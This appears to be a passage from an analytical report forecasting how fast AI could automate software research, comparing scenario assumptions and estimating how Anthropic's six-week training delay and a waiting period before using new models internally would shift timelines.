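| Pace of software progress, compared with recent years | Falls from 8 to 2.4 times within a year | Rises to about 10 times, then falls to about 5 | Rises to about 60 times within five months, then falls |
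| Years of overall progress in the first year | A little over 2 | A little over 4 | Nearly 9 |

The feedback loop weakens from the start with the lower inputs, while with the higher ones software doubles every day and a half at the peak. Nobody has measurements good enough to choose between these columns, and changing the other inputs would widen the range of results.

All three columns also assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between research labour and experiment compute. If the elasticity were 0.67 and the two inputs had equal weights, software progress on fixed chips could never exceed four times its starting pace, which would rule out the initial eightfold jump. At 0.83, the limit would be 32 times the starting pace, which would allow the first two columns but not the peak in the third.

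The share of research that still needs people matters just as much. If people still had to do 20% of the research, research labour could rise at most fivefold instead of 900-fold. If labour and compute were equally important, software progress would then be only about 2.2 times as fast. Forecasters who think agents will soon develop good research judgment will expect that 20% to disappear within a year or two, while those who give more weight to the rejected papers in the shadow evaluation will expect it to last longer.

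Forecasts of when automation will arrive depend heavily on which measurements the forecaster trusts. The AI Futures Project used to extrapolate the length of coding tasks that agents can complete. In August, Lifland and colleagues explained that they wanted other methods because nobody knows what task length would amount to full automation of coding, and because people disagree about whether the trend will steepen, which can change the forecast date greatly. Their preferred method takes the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, subtracts 1 to get the gain, and extrapolates that gain until it reaches the level they expect from an automated coder.

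That approach depends on knowing the current speed-up, and staff are poor judges of it. Naam prefers records of real work inside the companies. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that agents finish with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than either AI 2027 or METR's benchmark would imply. But Naam relies mainly on evidence from OpenAI and Google, while the November forecasts rely mainly on evidence from Anthropic, so some of the disagreement may come from real differences between the companies.

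### Why a six-week delay might cost three days

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would postpone pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The next day, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the postponement would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of its length. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

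The estimate is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. In a model of this kind, progress comes mainly from steadily accumulating better methods, and a training run that starts late can use whatever researchers have found in the meantime. Researchers could also use the chips set aside for the run to do experiments until it starts.

Changing how soon a lab may use its new models has a larger effect than postponing a single run, because it slows every cycle of AI improving AI rather than interrupting the process once. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve AI capabilities. If it did so throughout the transition to superhuman AI, Lifland estimates that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A waiting period of 60 to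 90 days, which Anthropic's chief executive wants to see in law, would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to five months. The estimates for this longer wait rest on the generous assumption that the rule applies to every small improvement from January 2027.

People who doubt that the loop is already strong should expect the opposite pattern. If AI contributes little to research, barring new models from research for two weeks would barely slow it. And if labs learn what works mainly from very large training runs, as the evidence on the Transformer suggests they sometimes do, postponing one by six weeks could delay progress by a good part of that time. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects its continuing research to make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. The company has also moved dozens of engineers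 from capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. These moves will slow the research further if human labour still matters as much as Anthropic's staff told METR it does.
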